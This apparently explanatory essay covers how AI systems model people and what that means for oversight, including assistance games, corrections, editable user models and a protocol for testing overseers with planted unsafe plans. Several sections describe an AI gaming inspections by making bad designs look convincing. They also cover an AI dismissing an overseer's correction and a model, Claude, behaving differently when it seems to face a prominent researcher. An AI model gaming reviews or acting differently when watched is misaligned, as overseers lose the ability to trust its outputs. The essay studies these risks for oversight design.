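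An AI that notices that its model of a person fits poorly can limit how much it learns from what it observes. One robot did this by multiplying each change to its estimate of a person's goals by the probability that the person was correcting something it could represent. If that probability was 20%, the estimate moved only a fifth as far as it otherwise would. In a study with 12 participants, this significantly reduced unintended learning when people corrected something the robot couldn't represent, and made no significant difference when they corrected something it could. Participants noticed that they had to undo fewer mistakes. They did not rate the robot significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted, probably because it still couldn't represent what they were correcting.

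The researchers suggest that a robot could also stop and ask, or, in some assistive tasks, dismiss a correction it can't explain. Dismissing corrections would be dangerous if the person were an overseer, because an order to stop may make no sense to the AI when the overseer has seen something its model leaves out. With Milli and colleagues' check for missing features, the AI instead keeps obeying when orders don't fit its model. An AI can combine the two ideas by carrying out the correction but drawing no conclusions from it about what the person wants elsewhere.

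### Asking instead of guessing

In an assistance game, such as the simple off-switch game, an AI and a person work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The AI does better if it finds out what the person wants, so it has a reason to watch, wait or ask. Training on approval of single replies gives it less reason to find out, because raters usually prefer being given an answer over being asked a question.

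Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

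A standard learning method failed to train an assistant to help a person build a house. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, and had the assistant use those predictions to plan ahead.

The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight of these human models and compared them with recordings of five real people. The table shows four of the models. Prediction error is the cross-entropy between a model's predictions and the actions of people building alone, and lower is better. An error of 1.9 means the model typically gave a person's actual next action a probability of about 15%.

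| Simulated person | Prediction error | House completed alone in 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizes reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% |
| Maximizes reward and plans ahead (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | | 42% |

The imitation model predicted single actions best, but it built far too slowly because its small errors accumulated. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building speed close to that of real people. Testing only next-action prediction would therefore have led to choosing the wrong model.

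Laidlaw and colleagues trained the final assistant with the simulated person that both imitated and planned. They had real people build the same house alone and with three assistants. On a five-point scale, participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

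This assistant could learn from what people did, but it couldn't ask them questions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar game, in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another, which knows the task, judges the result. Asking clarifying questions would then help the chatbot score well, and fooling the simulated user would not. This is only a proposal, and it too relies on a human model. If the simulated user always gives clear and correct answers, the chatbot may learn to expect such answers from everyone.

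An AI also needs a human model to decide when to ask its supervisor a question. Suppose the supervisor loses 3 units if the assistant makes the wrong choice between a patch and a repair, loses 0.5 in time by answering a question, and answers wrongly 10% of the time. If the assistant has no idea which option is better, the expected loss is 1.5 from guessing and 0.8 from asking, so it asks. If it is 95% sure, the expected loss from guessing is only 0.15, so it doesn't ask. But if a wrong model makes it confident in the wrong option, the supervisor will lose 3 each time, and the assistant will never discover the error because it doesn't ask.

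OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, partly addresses this. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values. The plant assistant should therefore follow an order to repair the valve even if it has inferred that the supervisor prefers patches. "Ordinarily" leaves room for cases like Rich's ticket clerk, where a literal answer would have been useless. But an AI can recognize those cases only if it has a model of what the person wants.

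### Letting people edit the model

People can't correct an assumption they don't know about. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot with a display that shows its estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Probes supply the estimates, and users can edit the estimates to see how the chatbot's answers change. In a user study, people liked seeing the estimates, felt more in control, and used the display to discover biased answers.

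These results concern how people experienced the display. Editing may not reliably correct the model, because probes can misread real users, and steering one assumption about a user can change others, as Holmov and colleagues found. A control labeled "education" might therefore change something else as well, and the user would have no way to tell.

Such a display should work best for facts that the person knows and the system doesn't. For example, if it shows an expected response time of one minute, a supervisor can point out that a colleague is away tonight. But a supervisor who is listed as "rarely" reading the inspection log may change this to "always" and sincerely believe the change is correct. Engineers should therefore test an overseer's reliability instead of letting the overseer edit the estimate.

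### The case for leaving human models out

All of these remedies depend on some model of the person. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, argues that researchers should also try to build AI without one. The transit-design example in the first section comes from this essay. It distinguishes what people really want from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as looking at a design and approving it. A human model captures those procedures, so it can help an AI get a bad design approved.

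Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones. An approved design then has an 82% chance of being good. Now suppose the AI knows what inspectors look for and makes its bad designs as convincing as its good ones. Inspectors who are as careful as before now approve 90% of both, so an approved design has a 50% chance of being good, the same as an uninspected one.

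Leaving out the human model does not fully solve the problem, because developers will change the system and try again if inspectors reject a design. A system that produces only bad designs has a 67% chance of getting at least one past the inspectors in five independent attempts. Kumar and Garrabrant think this retrying selects less strongly for designs that win approval than a system that itself searches for designs people will approve.

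They also worry about bugs. A programming error that reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving AI makes it bad at puzzles, but the same error in an AI that models human preferences may make it pursue exactly what people hate. OpenAI once had a bug like this while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. The error flipped the sign of the reward and of the penalty that kept the text natural. The model still wrote fluent text, but it was the sexually explicit kind that raters had been told to score lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

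Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agrees that modeling people makes manipulation easier but doubts that avoiding human models is a workable plan. He thinks the most useful AI systems will be those that know the most about what people want, and such systems can model people. Even the inspection argument has this problem, because a design that people approve of for good reasons already reflects information about their preferences. Developers could therefore leave human models out only if they could accept less useful systems, for example because governments had agreed on limits or one developer was far ahead. Shah also thinks losing independent review matters much less than getting the AI's goals right in the first place. As for bugs, he finds it implausible that developers would give an AI a goal that nobody could correct later. The GPT-2 case supports both sides, because the bug was real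 but the researchers could fix it.

Kumar and Garrabrant list several difficulties with avoiding human models. It isn't obvious how to use an AI that only proves theorems to improve people's future. Written specifications tend to leave out things people care about, which is why researchers turned to learning from people. Imitating human thinking may be the best way to perform well at some tasks. Even an abstract puzzle contains clues about the person who wrote it.

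Garrabrant later gave a different main reason for the proposal. Overseers may never be able to tell whether an AI's reasoning about people is helpful or manipulative, but they might be able to tell whether it is reasoning about people at all. Shah replied that this could work for systems somewhat more capable than humans, but that a much more capable one could learn about people quickly if it had a reason to. He thought improving human oversight was far more likely to succeed. Garrabrant claimed only that the proposal carried different risks and that too few people were studying it, not that it was likely to work.

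### What remains of the proposal

Leading AI systems now learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they have human models before anyone trains them on approval. This makes the original proposal to avoid human models largely out of date for general-purpose systems. It still makes sense for specialized ones. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes needs no model of its users, and experiments can check its predictions. Shah and Garrabrant agree that it is safer to use AI for science and engineering than for sales and marketing.

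The argument that an inspection is more useful when the AI hasn't been fitted to it also applies to systems that do model people. Developers can partly prevent such fitting by controlling what information reaches the AI. They can keep some reviewers' judgments out of training, change what those reviewers look for, and not tell the AI who will review its work. Claude's behavior changed slightly when its user seemed to be a prominent AI researcher, which suggests that reviewers' identities are worth hiding. It is even better for developers to check results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether the valve is actually closed.

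None of this makes a review fully independent, because an AI that has read about human reviewers in general can still guess what a hidden reviewer will like. A hidden review also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time developers change a system because of what the review found, they select for systems that pass it, as with the repeated transit designs. They therefore need new reviewers and new tests from time to time.

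### A protocol for testing a model of an overseer

If a system's safety depends on what an overseer will do, its developers should test their assumptions about the overseer before relying on them. The plant assistant's developers could run the following test.

1. **State the assumption.** An example is "supervisors reject at least 95% of unsafe plans within two minutes." The developers also record the conditions it covers, including the workload, the screen, the training and the time of night.
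2. **Make predictions in advance.** The developers freeze the model and write down what it predicts for each supervisor and condition, and which results would count as failure. They do the same for a crude alternative, such as "everyone approves everything," because a model that can't beat it has learned nothing useful about individuals.
3. **Test new people.** Nobody whose data went into the model takes part. The group includes beginners, night workers and people who have used the assistant for months, since they may have stopped checking.
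4. **Test new conditions, and combine them.** Boeing's simulator test for the 737 MAX did not combine them. Supervisors should face an unsafe plan during an outage, late in a shift and after fifty routine approvals. They should work with the version of the assistant that the plant will actually use.
5. **Plant unsafe plans rarely, and stop them from running.** People watch more closely if they expect mistakes. The assistant should not be able to tell which plans are planted, and nobody should train it on the results.
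6. **Check the reasons as well as the decisions.** A supervisor may reject an unsafe plan only because it is long. The developers can vary the length and the danger separately, ask some supervisors to explain their decisions, and look at which pages they opened. The OFMspert experiments showed how much the answer can depend on who judges a person's intentions.
7. **Report every individual.** Suppose ten supervisors each see 20 unsafe plans. If eight catch all of them and two catch half, the average is 90%, but whenever one of those two is on duty alone, half of the unsafe plans get through.
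8. **Repeat the test** after any update that changes how often the assistant asks, what it shows or how reliable it is.

The number of planted plans limits what such a test can show. To be 95% confident that supervisors miss fewer than 5% of unsafe plans, the developers need 59 planted plans with no misses. For a limit of 1%, they need 299. With 20 supervisors and one planted plan each per week, reaching 59 takes three weeks, but each supervisor sees only three. Someone who misses half of all unsafe plans has a 12.5% chance of catching all three. The plant can extend the test for months, or it can add a safeguard that works even when the supervisor misses the problem, such as a lock that keeps the pump off while the valve is open.
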